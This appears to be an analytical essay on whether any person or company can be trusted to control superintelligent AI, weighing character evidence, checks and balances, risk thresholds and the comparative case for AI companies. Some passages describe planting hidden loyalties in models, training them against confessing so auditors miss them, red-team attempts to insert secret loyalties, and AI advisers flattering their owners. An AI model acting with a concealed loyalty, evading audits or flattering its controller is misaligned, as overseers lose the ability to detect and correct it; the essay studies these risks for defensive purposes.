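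The next step in the argument is that secure power would remove competition and fear. Even the strongest monarchs could lose their thrones and see their families tortured, but the owner of an unrivalled superintelligence would not have to worry about this. Herd thinks people behave better when they are safe, and become better people over time, so secure power "probably purifies". He says the psychological literature supports him indirectly, but nobody has ever had power this secure, and experiments on power have not come close to reproducing that security. In an earlier discussion, he called hereditary monarchy the closest historical analogy and said that many monarchs were pretty good and many were really bad. Thinking about it had made him less certain.

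This step also has a gap, because secure power would remove the fear of punishment along with the fear of rivals. Herd says much more about the cruelty that fear causes than about the cruelty it prevents, so it is unclear whether the ruler would get better or worse overall.

Herd then argues that an honest AI adviser would correct the ruler's mistakes. Dictators have made terrible decisions because their advisers were afraid to tell them the truth. Herd predicts that a superintelligent adviser would flatter the ruler only on request, and that the ruler would remember having made the request. He concedes that current systems are very sycophantic, meaning they tell users what they want to hear, but he expects this to improve because a system that cannot distinguish truth from flattery would be bad at strategy. This reasoning doesn't apply to a system that can tell the two apart but has learned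 that its owner prefers flattery. Herd also admits that people avoid those who raise painful questions, and that this will tempt rulers to ask for flattery.

Finally, a ruler would have to give up very little to be generous. People give little to strangers, but few give nothing. A ruler could make everyone on Earth rich with one instruction and hardly notice the loss, so even slight goodwill might be enough. This is the strongest step in Herd's argument if AI really could produce that much, but it works less well for things that AI can't make plentiful. For example, a ruler who wants everyone to follow one religion can't achieve that and also leave people free to choose.

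From this, Herd predicts a 90–99% chance of a good or very good outcome if one person gains lasting control of a superintelligence, and a 1–10% chance of a very bad one. These estimates are intuitive, and he says he could not find better evidence in any direction because so few people have studied the question.

Herd's caveats are as important as his numbers. He says repeatedly that one-person rule is not safe, and that a sadistic ruler could create a future worse than extinction. He would prefer a slowdown or a pause, or an AI aligned to good values rather than to one person's orders. If people must rule, he thinks a small cooperative group is probably safer than an individual, and better still if the public directs it. He also thinks it matters a lot who the ruler is, so he suggests putting a lot of effort into the 2028 US presidential election.

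### What his critics answered

Cousin_it's main evidence is that subjects have usually fared worse when rulers had more power over them. He also cites Leopold, who was good to the Belgians while brutalising the Congolese. Leopold's character was the same in both cases, so Cousin_it concludes that the difference in power explains the difference in treatment. But Leopold also had more to gain from forced labour in the Congo, so Herd can explain the same case by greed. Either explanation suggests that a ruler's conduct is hard to predict from his character alone.

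Greed explains cousin_it's next case less completely. The early United States didn't need Native Americans' labour but treated them terribly anyway. Herd answers that it wanted their land, and that a ruler with superintelligence wouldn't need to take anyone's resources. Cousin_it doubts that such a ruler would choose to spend resources on us, since he could instead create new creatures he liked better, or keep some people and discard the rest. Even a ruler who cared about everyone might impose an ideology on them, for example by forcing gay people into conversion therapy.

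Cousin_it also doubts that wealth makes people generous. He argues that if people were good enough by nature, there would not be so much easily preventable homelessness today. Herd replies that even 1% of a vastly larger economy would make everyone better off than they have ever been. That reply is reasonable if there is one secure ruler. If several rulers compete, cousin_it expects the winners to be those who waste the least on ordinary people, and Herd agrees that competition would be dangerous.

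The two disagree most about what would happen if many people had powerful AI. Herd fears that if many people have AI that can invent weapons and build better AI, one of them will eventually use it to cause a catastrophe. Preventing this would require a defence against every possible weapon, or surveillance so complete that it would concentrate power again. Cousin_it thinks defences will improve along with attacks, so that one person's AI could cure a virus that another person's AI had designed. Neither has much evidence about weapons that don't exist yet. Herd later wrote that their points were mostly compatible, since cousin_it was arguing against giving AI to an elite and he was arguing against giving everyone an AI capable of taking over the world.

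Other readers objected to Herd's psychological assumptions. One argued that comfort breeds complacency, because people often improve morally only when hardship forces them to. The reader said it would be surprising if a three-year-old who got whatever he requested, and never faced a challenge without asking for one, grew into the best version of himself. A ruler might never ask the AI for moral guidance, or might first ask it for a strange change to his own mind that made him less likely to want guidance later.

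Herd answered that his argument did not require anyone's values to change, because the average person's values would produce good results if applied with enough power and intelligence. This simplifies the argument but drops the claim that power makes people better. If power doesn't make people better, the outcome depends much more on who the ruler is at the start.

The same reader pointed out that the AI would steer the ruler. Herd expects reflection to lead most people to something like libertarian utilitarianism, which would give others much freedom and welfare and still leave the ruler plenty for himself. But an AI adviser could just as truthfully tell the ruler that studying Confucianism, Christianity or Scientology would make him happier. If so, the people who train it strongly influence what the ruler comes to believe, and someone has to judge their character too.

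Another commenter noted that many people who are already physically safe still worry about what others think of them. A dictator might therefore control culture to protect his reputation. Such worry among safe people is some of the best evidence against Herd's second step, because anyone can observe it now. Herd accepted the point but thought that status anxiety was far milder than fear of torture, and that making people's lives better would be the easiest way to be admired. He also acknowledged that a ruler could have the AI force everyone to admire him.

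### How common dangerous people are

Herd has guessed that about 99% of people have more empathy than sadism, and that the same is true of about 95% of those in control of projects to build human-level AI. In reply, another writer cited rough figures of 6% of people for narcissism, 4% for sadism and 1–10% for psychopathy, depending on the definition. Allowing for overlap, perhaps 10% of people have at least one of these traits. The writer also guessed that the odds of narcissism and psychopathy are about five times as high among future leaders of such projects as among people in general.

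If that multiplier applied to the whole 10%, the odds would rise from 1:9 to 5:9, and about 36% of those leaders would have one of the traits. This would be alarming, but most leaders would still have none of them. The writer was much more pessimistic, guessing that over half of the population are already malevolent or would be corrupted by extreme power, and that over half of the rest would cause a disaster despite good intentions. That would leave fewer than 25% who would rule well.

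So the prevalence figures, which come from studies, explain only part of the disagreement. Most of it is about how extreme power would affect people without these traits, and both sides are guessing about that. The two sides also count different things. A narcissist with more empathy than sadism would pass Herd's test, but he could still want worshippers more than he wants people to be free.

Herd has since estimated that under 1% of people are simply sadistic towards most beings. But he agrees that malevolent people are overrepresented in positions of power, and says this makes his proposal far from a safe bet. He adds that viciousness is not the only route to power, since people also gain it by seeming trustworthy and cooperative. That would help only if the people judging them could tell whether they really were.

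Perhaps the most serious problem for Herd is that people have to compete for power before it becomes secure. He thinks competition makes people worse, and whoever wins control of a superintelligence will probably have just been through the most intense competition of their life. Kokotajlo used to think the best protection was for good people to build human-level AI first. He now expects the situation to be so chaotic that good people will be tempted to abuse their power too. For instance, leaders might worry that if they gave up control they would stand trial for reckless decisions they had made along the way, and ask their AI how to avoid a trial.

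## The case for relying on checks instead of people

If power over AI will tempt even good people, choosing controllers carefully may not be enough. The alternative is to assume that controllers are bad and limit what they can get away with. The philosopher David Hume endorsed this approach to designing governments in *Of the Independency of Parliament*, where he held that "every man ought to be supposed a knave" who cares only about his private interest. Without that assumption, he thought, people's only security would be their rulers' goodwill, which was no security at all.

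Hume admitted it was strange for a maxim to be true in politics but "false in fact". He attributed this to people behaving worse in groups. A man whose party approves of him soon learns to despise his opponents' complaints, so honour restrains him less than in private life.

Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001), who criticise the maxim, describe another common reason for it: bad behaviour can do so much harm that designers should plan for the worst case rather than the average one. A bank locks its vault even though most of its customers are honest. This reason applies to powerful AI even if Herd is right that most people would rule well, because one person who ruled badly could do irreversible harm.

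In *The Federalist 51* (1788), James Madison explained how to build a government on this assumption. He considered elections the main control on rulers, but he thought experience had shown that "auxiliary precautions" were also needed. The best precaution was to give the officials in each branch both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the other branches, so that ambition would counteract ambition. An opposition politician who could win votes by exposing a president's misuse of AI has such a motive, whatever their character.

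### What has to be shown

Relying on checks changes the claim that needs evidence. "This person is good" becomes "this person could not get away with abuse". The chance of a successful abuse is

P(success) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

Evidence about character bears on the probability that a controller will try to misuse the AI, and evidence about checks bears mostly on the probability that an attempt will succeed. Assuming the worst about every controller means setting the first probability to 1. If good tests show that a determined attempt would succeed only 2% of the time, the risk from one attempt is at most 2%, whoever is in charge.

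But a controller might try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, ten attempts have an 18% chance of at least one success. So when a check blocks an abuse, someone also has to notice the attempt and remove the person who made it.

It is easier to test whether safeguards would stop a leader from abusing power than whether the leader would try. A company can pay people to attack its safeguards, but nobody can test a chief executive by offering them a realistic chance to rule the country. Checks are much less useful against bad judgement, because a board's power to stop abuses doesn't improve an incompetent leader's decisions.

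### Four conditions for a working check

Checkers have to be independent of the controller, know what is happening, have the power to stop it, and keep that power when the controller resists. A check that fails any of these conditions may be useless.

**Independence.** Madison wanted the members of each branch to have as little say as possible in appointing or paying the members of the others. He made an exception for appointing judges, partly because judges with permanent tenure would soon stop feeling dependent on whoever had appointed them. Evidence of independence therefore includes who appoints the checkers, who pays them, who can dismiss them and where they hope to work next. Hume observed that the House of Commons had the legal power to take everything from the Crown, but held back because the Crown had so many offices to give its members. He thought this influence protected the constitution.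 An AI company that often hires people from its regulator has similar influence over that regulator, even if it bribes no one.

There is good experimental evidence that checkers can be captured. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal standard when the true figures were typically higher. The researchers tried a different system at 233 of 473 plants. According to the evaluation organisation 3ie, the new system assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had independent agencies recheck some of their reports. In the second year it also paid a bonus for accuracy. Auditors became more truthful. The trial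 changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from independence alone. The rechecks also worked because someone could measure the pollution again, and there is often no comparable way to find out whether an AI system has a hidden goal.

Checkers need to learn about an abuse while they can still stop it. A company might give them thousands of documents and leave out the important one, so the volume of disclosure is weak evidence that they will. A better test is to hide a known problem and see whether they find it.

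**Power to act.** A written right to stop a project is the minimum. It is better evidence if the checkers have already used that right when doing so was costly. How they make decisions also matters. If self-interest influences only the majority of a senate, Hume wrote, the whole body acts as if it had no honest members. Suppose again that five officials are independently willing to stop an abuse:

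| Chance that each official is willing | Any one can stop it | Three of five must agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 83% | 16% |
| 50% | 97% | 50% |
| 70% | 99.8% | 84% |

Letting any one official block a decision gives much better protection against abuse, but it also lets a foolish or corrupt official block good decisions. Madison similarly worried that a president with an absolute veto over laws might be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and might use it treacherously on extraordinary ones.

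A controller who wants to escape a check may dismiss the checkers, cut their budget, rewrite their rules or ignore them. The best evidence that a check would survive is a serious attempt to remove it that failed. Without such an attempt, we can ask who would have to consent to the check's removal, how long that would take and who would find out. Hume pointed out that it is hard to set the right counterweight to one person's power, because people differ so much in ambition, ability and courage. A check that restrains one chief executive may therefore be too weak to restrain the next.

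### Rules on how AI may be used

Forethought's report on coups recommends several remedies that could meet these conditions. One is to write rules against helping with coups into government contracts to buy AI and into model specs, the documents that describe how an AI system should behave. The rules would require the system to follow the law and refuse to help anyone evade a developer's security or insert a secret loyalty.

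Anthropic has already written a rule of this kind. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the company intends its model to have. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, the constitution tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

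Such a rule mainly provides power to act, because every copy of the model can refuse immediately. It is weak on independence and survival, because Anthropic wrote the rule, trains the model and can change both. Mowshowitz argues in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that it is much too early to make the constitution hard to amend, because it is at best a second draft. That seems right, but it means the rule restrains Anthropic's leaders only for as long as they leave it in place. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) warn in *The Code Is Not the Law* that talk of a constitution may obscure who has power over the model's behaviour and who is accountable for it.

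Contracts are more likely to last because a government can't change a supplier's terms by itself, although it could look for a more compliant supplier. Forethought also concedes that good rules are hard to write. Some steps towards a coup are legal, and misuse may look like ordinary lobbying or security work until someone reviews many sessions together. Forethought therefore wants companies to log how people use their systems and review the logs.

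### Audits for hidden loyalties

How much a clean audit shows depends on how often auditors find hidden loyalties when they exist. If auditors find 60% of them and never raise a false alarm, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.4, or 2.5, in favour of the model having no hidden loyalty. If they find 95%, the ratio is 20.

Researchers can estimate this rate by planting hidden behaviours in models. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models with planted behaviours and an AI investigator that tries to find them. The investigator's success varied greatly with how the models were trained. Hidden behaviours were harder to find in models trained on demonstrations than in those trained on synthetic documents, and better training against confessing made them harder still to find. A dishonest controller would pick the training method whose hidden behaviours auditors are worst at detecting,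 so the detection rate for that method matters more than the average.

Forethought wants independent auditors to see a model's training data, internals and preferably code. It cites an experiment in which teams with access to the training data found a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026) says that current methods can miss narrow loyalties that affect an AI's behaviour only under specific conditions. It advises governments to get their evaluation tools from a different source than the systems they evaluate, because a company whose AI conducted its own audit could corrupt both the AI and the audit.

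### Shared capabilities and several suppliers

Sharing capabilities helps other people understand and resist what a controller is doing. How much to share depends on the capability. Forethought would usually make AI that is good at strategy widely available, but give hacking abilities first to the people who secure critical systems. Employees and auditors would get access to the AI that does AI research, so that nobody could use it to give an AI system a loyalty too sophisticated for the others to detect. Military capabilities are too dangerous to share widely, so several government bodies would oversee them. Giving more people access makes a coup harder but also makes theft or terrorism easier, which is a serious danger for weapons design.

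Forethought also wants governments to use several independent AI projects to develop military systems, so that a controller who corrupted one supplier would still face the others' systems. If three suppliers each had an independent 10% chance of having a secret loyalty, the chance that all three had one would be 0.1%. If all three built their systems with AI from the same project, that chance could be as high as 10%.

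However, the chance that at least one of the three suppliers is disloyal is 27%, compared with 10% for a single supplier. Since coups have succeeded with a few battalions, one disloyal supplier might be enough. Diversity helps only if the loyal systems can stop the disloyal ones, and a government should test this before relying on it. Forethought's rule that no individual should control enough military AI for a coup addresses the same problem.

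Forethought admits that a leader could remove many of these remedies on the way to seizing power, but it gives several reasons to adopt them anyway. Other powerful people would lose influence if some of the remedies disappeared, so they might resist. A leader has no good excuse for removing a safeguard that barely slows researchers down. And many people might seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so even a removable safeguard could prevent some attempts.

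The most direct evidence would come from what Forethought calls system-level stress-testing. A team plays a corrupt insider and tries, in realistic conditions, to get access to a model without guardrails and to insert a secret loyalty. The team should have a chief executive's permissions. If it fails repeatedly, that is good evidence that a real executive would fail too, unless the executive would have much better AI than the team.

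### Whether distrust makes people worse

Frey (1997) argues in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* that laws which treat people as knaves weaken their good motives. If so, checks could increase the number of attempted abuses they have to stop.

*Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine "The Moral Sentiments"* (Bowles, 2008) reviewed 41 experiments and found that incentives usually undermined ethical motives, though in a few cases they strengthened them. When six day care centres in Haifa began fining parents for collecting their children late, parents were late twice as often, and this continued after the fines ended. In another experiment, people in the role of employees chose how much to produce for an employer. They produced less when the employer imposed a minimum, and over half produced only the minimum. Most said afterwards that the minimum was a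 sign of distrust.

Weak checks may be the worst kind. Villagers in Colombia played a game about sharing a forest, with fines too small to make overuse unprofitable. They behaved well for two rounds but almost entirely selfishly by the end. Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2000) similarly found that people fulfilled a contract when enforcement was strong or weak, but not when it was in between.

Suppose a controller has a 5% chance of attempting an abuse, and an attempt would succeed 80% of the time without a check. The risk of a successful abuse is then 4%. If a check doubles the chance of an attempt but cuts the chance of success to 5%, the risk falls to 0.5%. If it cuts the chance of success only to 50%, the risk rises to 5%. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured crowding out in people who could seize a country. But they suggest that the objection has much more force against weak checks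 than against effective ones. Frey himself wants constitutions strict enough to deter exploitation.

Crowding out probably matters more for information. Outsiders will always depend partly on engineers who mention a problem without being asked, and people who feel like suspects may do this less. The experiments that Bowles reviewed suggest ways to limit the damage. In one, the threat of a fine reduced what people gave back by 38% when the person threatening it demanded most of the gains, but by only 8% when that person demanded an equal split. People often cooperated more when peers who had nothing to gain punished them, or when they were assured that those who didn't cooperate would be punished. Similarly, a company that wants to be careful may be more willing to cooperate if the rules also bind its competitors.

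### Checks as a way to seize power

Fear of a coup can help someone gain power. A president could warn that AI executives are planning a takeover, put supporters in charge of overseeing them and gain control of the most capable models that way. An executive could justify secrecy by warning of a government takeover. These warnings might be sincere, since people who fear that the other side will seize power often want more power themselves.

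Madison saw this problem in proposals to protect minorities by setting up an authority independent of society. Such an authority might side with the majority anyway, or turn against everyone. He preferred to divide power among so many groups that an unjust majority was unlikely to form.

An alarm is less trustworthy when the person who raises it also chooses the checkers. Forethought proposes sharing information about AI projects with legislators from all major parties. If the government ran a single central project, the legislature might have to approve its top appointments. These arrangements work less well when one party controls every branch of government, but they make it harder to present a purge as a safety measure.

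### When controllers no longer need people

A court order stops a chief executive only because staff, banks and police act on it. Hume wrote in *Of the First Principles of Government* that a sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like animals, but had to lead his soldiers "like men, by their opinion". If AI replaced the soldiers, a ruler would no longer depend on their cooperation. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), AI surveillance might also let a state shut down protests before they had any effect.

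*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) adds that perfect enforcement by AI agents could end civil disobedience and would give great legal power to whoever controls the agents. A company could tell its agents not to enforce laws that hurt its business, without any change to the written law.

This is the most serious objection to relying on checks, because it threatens nearly all of them at once. AI systems that refuse illegal orders could make up for some of the loss of humans who would refuse them, but only if the controller can't retrain those systems. Forethought also wants employees to keep their influence after AI could replace them, with different human teams controlling different stages of development. This arrangement would slow a company down somewhat, and its leaders would be tempted to abandon it in a close race.

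Evidence about checks therefore goes out of date. A stress test run when a company needed a thousand engineers shows little about the same company when it needs ten. Outsiders would have to repeat the test as AI took over more of the work, and fix whatever failed while the controller still depended on enough people for them to be able to stop it.

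## How strict the standard should be, and the case that nobody can meet it

Good character and good checks can make a controller less likely to abuse powerful AI, but neither can rule it out. So someone has to decide how much risk to accept. That depends on how much people would gain if the controller used the AI well, and how much they would lose if the controller used it badly.

### A threshold for the risk of abuse

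Let B be the benefit of giving someone control if they use it well, and L the loss if they abuse it, both compared with withholding control. If the probability of abuse is p, giving them control is worth, on average,

(1 − p) × B − p × L

Withholding control is worth zero by definition, so granting it is better only if

p < B / (B + L)

If L is 99 times B, the threshold is 1/100, or 1%.

Suppose a controller has a 10% chance of abusing the power before anyone examines them. The odds of good behaviour are then 9 to 1, and they have to reach 99 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, so the evidence needs a combined ratio of 99/9, or 11. The kept promise in the earlier example had a ratio of about 1.19. Fourteen such promises would be enough if they were independent, which they rarely are. A single test would be enough if every trustworthy controller passed it and fewer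 than one in eleven untrustworthy ones did.

Fairly simple assumptions can produce a loss 99 times the benefit. Suppose that powerful AI would benefit people equally in each of the next 1,000 years, that abuse would permanently destroy those benefits, and that withholding control means waiting ten years for an arrangement that is certain to be safe. Granting control now would gain ten years of benefits and risk the other 990. On these assumptions, the threshold is the length of the wait divided by 1,000 years. A shorter wait makes the standard stricter, because there is less to gain by not waiting.

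The likelihood ratio needed is L/B multiplied by the starting odds of abuse:

| Length of the wait | Threshold | Ratio needed from a 1% start | From 10% | From 36% | From 75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 years | 10% | none | 1 | 5 | 27 |
| 10 years | 1% | 1 | 11 | 55 | 297 |
| 1 year | 0.1% | 10 | 111 | 555 | 2,997 |

The starting estimates of 1% and 10% are the ends of Herd's range, and those of 36% and 75% come from the figures of a more pessimistic opponent in the debate about his argument. With a ten-year wait, a starting estimate of 1% requires no evidence, while one of 75% requires a ratio of 297. Two people can therefore agree on what a company's record shows and still disagree about whether it is enough.

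The threshold also depends on what people care about. Someone who counts only the next 50 years would accept a 20% risk to avoid a ten-year wait. Waiting also harms people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The standard should be looser if the safer arrangement might never arrive, because that makes B larger. It should be stricter if a controller could do something worse than destroy the benefits, such as torture people.

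Checks can also lower the risk. A check that stopped nine in ten attempts would reduce a 10% starting risk to 1%, but a 75% starting risk only to 7.5%.

### Why perhaps nobody qualifies

One reason to think that nobody can meet a 1% threshold, whatever their character, is that nobody has ever held this kind of power. To be 95% confident that the rate of abuse was below 1%, we would have to watch 299 people with this power and see no abuse. All our evidence is about people with less power, who could still lose their jobs, their money or their liberty.

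Some people may behave well in every situation that a tester could set up, but abuse power once nobody can punish them. If 3% of those who pass every test are like this, someone who passes still has a 3% chance of abusing the power. Adding more tests of the same kind doesn't lower that chance, and the controllers themselves may not know whether they would abuse it. Herd would reply that secure power tends to improve people, so the share could be tiny. He may be right, but nobody has shown that it is below 1%.

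The people who seek this power are also not a random sample, because some traits help people rise and some people choose to stay away. One online commenter thinks everyone is corruptible, would refuse control of a superintelligence for that reason, and counts the refusal in their own favour. The commenter trusts Claude's decency more than that of one AI company's chief executive, but would not give Claude the power either. If people who distrust themselves drop out, too many of the remaining candidates will be people who have never worried about being corrupted. However, some people enter the field because they fear what a worse person would do with the technology, so wanting control is only moderate evidence against someone.

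The standard should also account for permanence, because the power may outlast its first holder. *What is the counterfactual to an aligned AI?*, a 2023 forum post by a self-described newcomer to AI safety, asks whether there is anyone the reader would trust both with absolute power and with choosing who gets it next. The choice of successor matters because the risk accumulates. If each holder has an independent 1% chance of abusing the power, the chance that at least one does so is about 10% over ten holders and about 40% over fifty. A threshold that considers only the first controller is therefore too lenient if that person can hand on the power without anyone else's consent.

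The post then suggests that AI which obeys its owners will very likely lead to a permanent dystopia, but that doesn't follow. If we can't show that the risk of abuse is below 1%, the risk could still be below 1%, or it could be 2% or 60%. The argument that nobody qualifies is about what anyone can show beforehand, and it could be right even if most candidates would not abuse their power.

In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares advise policymakers who are convinced of the danger to give the heads of AI companies no influence. They think a plan that fails if one of these executives refuses is not a real plan. Their impression, from public reports and private dealings, is that the executives are not honest or rule-abiding enough to make deals with. They also think the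 executives could do little good if they tried. If Sam Altman tried to shut down OpenAI, the company and Microsoft might well replace him, and if OpenAI did close, somebody else would build the technology.

If a policymaker really needs a company leader's input, they suggest Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as the least bad option, because he is the only such leader they have seen consistently keep his word. They have low confidence in this suggestion and call it purely relative. They have also heard of people who felt forced to start rival companies because they feared Hassabis so much.

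Outsiders can't check the private dealings, and Yudkowsky and Soares tell readers new to the subject not to just take their word about whose accounts to trust. Their main argument applies regardless of anyone's character. In another supplement, *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, they say that no team using anything like modern methods could build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe. If they are right, the probability of catastrophe is close to 100% even with trustworthy people in charge, and evidence of honesty can't lower it. Someone who rejects that technical claim could still accept the advice to give company heads no veto, because people with billions of dollars at stake shouldn't be judges in their own case.

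### The comparative reply

The threshold formula assigns a value of zero to withholding control. That is right only if withholding it from one controller keeps it from everyone. Many people in the industry think someone will build powerful AI anyway, so they see the useful question as who would be the least bad controller.

Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the charitable funder Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, defends this view in a July 2025 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He disagrees with the common description of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would like to slow down but fears that the others won't. He thinks too many of the other companies don't believe in the risks or don't mind them, and would be delighted if Anthropic left. He compares the situation to fighting tigers in the wilderness,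 where nobody would accuse you of betraying a deal with the tigers. Even if everyone who shared his worries quit the field, he expects that progress would slow only slightly.

Karnofsky doesn't ask the public for trust. He warns against trusting a company because of any one pledge or governance mechanism, since the company may later decide the pledge was a mistake. He suggests comparing the company's whole record with those of rivals that are also trying to succeed, or else trusting no AI company at all. He is married to Anthropic's president and says he isn't a neutral party.

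Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in late 2025 to work on Claude's constitution, defends the company by comparison with the alternatives, while conceding nearly all of the case against it. He thinks there is a double-digit percent chance that the technology being built by Anthropic and similar companies will destroy humanity's future. He also thinks that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and that a wiser world would forbid all of them from trying. In his view, the benefits alone don't justify the risk, so the only viable excuse is that someone else would build it anyway. But he feels worse about the AI landscape when he imagines it without Anthropic, because he expects the company to do useful things that others wouldn't, such as sharing evidence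 of danger. He has accepted shares in the company, at least for now, and acknowledges that they could bias him.

Amodei (2026), himself a controller, makes a similar claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He says he founded Anthropic on the theory that its existence could lower the total risk from AI, partly by getting rivals to copy its safety practices. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice.

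The comparison changes the mathematics. Suppose that if this controller doesn't get the power, another will, with probability q of abusing it. Then withholding is worth (1 − q) × B − q × L, and the condition for granting control becomes

p < q

B and L drop out completely. A controller with a 30% chance of abuse passes if the alternative has a 31% chance. More generally, if r is the probability that someone else would get the power anyway, the threshold is

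(1 − r) × B / (B + L) + r × q

If the absolute threshold is 1% and a rival is 20% likely to abuse the power, the combined threshold is 20% when r is 100%, 10.5% when r is 50%, and 2.9% when r is 10%. Most of the dispute over how strict to be is therefore about r.

### Whether someone would build it anyway

Karnofsky's estimate of r depends largely on what he believes other leaders want. In the 2025 interview he said he would be very surprised if people like Elon Musk secretly wished they could slow down. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Amodei proposed coordinated limits on the pace of AI development in September 2026, and that Musk and Altman both responded favourably. Their praise did not commit them to any limits, but it is some evidence that Karnofsky was too pessimistic, at least about American companies.

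China is the harder case. Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first. Lifland (2026) disagrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if that failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing the race.

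Nobody can know whether the negotiation would work before somebody tries it. That is a problem for people who treat r as close to zero, and also for those who treat it as close to 100%, because an alternative may be possible even if nobody has tried it. Lifland himself keeps the comparative argument as a fallback.

The probability also depends partly on how many people believe the argument. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* (2026) describes a vicious cycle in which developers loosen their safety commitments for fear of falling behind, which speeds up development and gives them a reason to loosen further. Every competitor can claim to be the least bad. If five companies each say they are safer than the other four, at least four of them are wrong. The claim alone is therefore very weak evidence about the company making it, and the stories about people who founded companies out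 of fear of Hassabis suggest that it has added competitors.

A careful company that joins a race adds a competitor without removing the others. Suppose that without a careful company, the winner is 20% likely to cause a disaster. A careful company would be 5% likely to cause one if it won, but it has a 25% chance of winning. If it joins, the total risk is 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 20%, or about 16%. But if its presence makes the others hurry and raises their risk to 25%, the total returns to 20%. Amodei accepts that being ahead makes it easier to pull rivals towards better practices and also speeds up the field. He says Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall. Outsiders have no good way to measure either effect, and Carlsmith adds that anyone who imagines a world without Anthropic should also imagine what its staff would be doing instead.

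Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years of doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He said both companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). He is one person, and even if both companies care too little about safety, one could still be clearly better than the other. But he gave up a job over this concern, so his account deserves some weight.

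A true claim that one company is safer than others is easy to mistake for a claim that it is safe. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that Anthropic benefits from observers "grading on a curve". They say Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-level catastrophe at 10–25%. By the absolute formula, a 10% risk is acceptable only if the loss is less than nine times the benefit, and a 25% risk only if it is less than three times. Few people would say the end of civilisation is so small a loss. Amodei now rejects the idea that the risk is a fixed number and thinks the right choices can make it very small, but a company has to show that it has made those choices before anyone can conclude that it is safe.

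In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Soares says he doesn't know whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you think you can do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it. This suggests judging whether a company sincerely regrets the race by how hard it works to change those circumstances, for example by supporting limits that would take away its lead. A company that merely finds the race a convenient excuse would mostly avoid doing so.

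The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because they are advising different people. Karnofsky and Carlsmith were mostly explaining where they chose to work. A single job applicant can't stop anyone from building AI, so r is close to 100% for that applicant and the comparative standard is the right one. Yudkowsky and Soares were advising governments, which can restrict every company in their territory and negotiate with other countries. r is therefore lower for governments, and they should apply something much closer to the absolute standard.

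### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually will be here.

A company that asks for trust should bear the burden of proof, because it has most of the evidence, it gains the most from being believed, and everyone else is harmed if the trust is misplaced. Outsiders who refuse don't have to prove anything about its motives. This rule will sometimes be unfair to a company that deserves trust and can't prove it. But if L is 99 times B, wrongly refusing a good controller does a ninety-ninth as much harm as wrongly accepting a bad one.

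The company should also say which standard it claims to meet. To meet the absolute standard, it needs evidence strong enough to bring the risk below B/(B + L). To meet the comparative standard, it has to show that others would build the technology anyway, that it is safer than they are, and that it isn't making them more dangerous. Meeting the comparative standard would be a good reason to work for the company or buy from it rather than from a rival, but not a reason for a legislature to exempt it from checks. Karpf makes a similar argument about Amodei's plan to slow the industry down, saying that the chief executive of the company that is winning the race and about to sell shares to the public is a poor choice to decide the industry's pace, however genuine his concern.

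Critics who say a company is acting in bad faith, and not just that it hasn't earned trust, must support that accusation with evidence. *The MisAnthropic Statement* makes both claims. Its signers include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the legal scholar Laurence Tribe, and the Center for AI Safety, which announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had joined. The statement says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, yet races to build it first. Supporting that claim takes little more than the company's own words. The statement also says Anthropic uses "safety branding" to court investors, has lobbied for self-serving regulation, and is attempting to amass power. Those are claims about motive, and the statement's three sentences provide no evidence for them. The list of signers, which includes a cofounder of Anthropic's competitor xAI, doesn't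 provide any either.

To show bad faith, critics need evidence that would be much less likely if the company had made an honest mistake. A weakened pledge is poor evidence of bad faith, because an honest company might also change its mind. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum post about Anthropic's ethics, has a better example. According to its summary of the case against the company, Anthropic put concealed clauses in severance agreements that stopped former staff from criticising it, and a cofounder then falsely described the agreements as ambiguous. Former employees reportedly say the clauses were explicit, which anyone with the agreements could check. If the employees are right, the cofounder's statement was false, but critics would still need to show that the cofounder knew this before calling it a lie.

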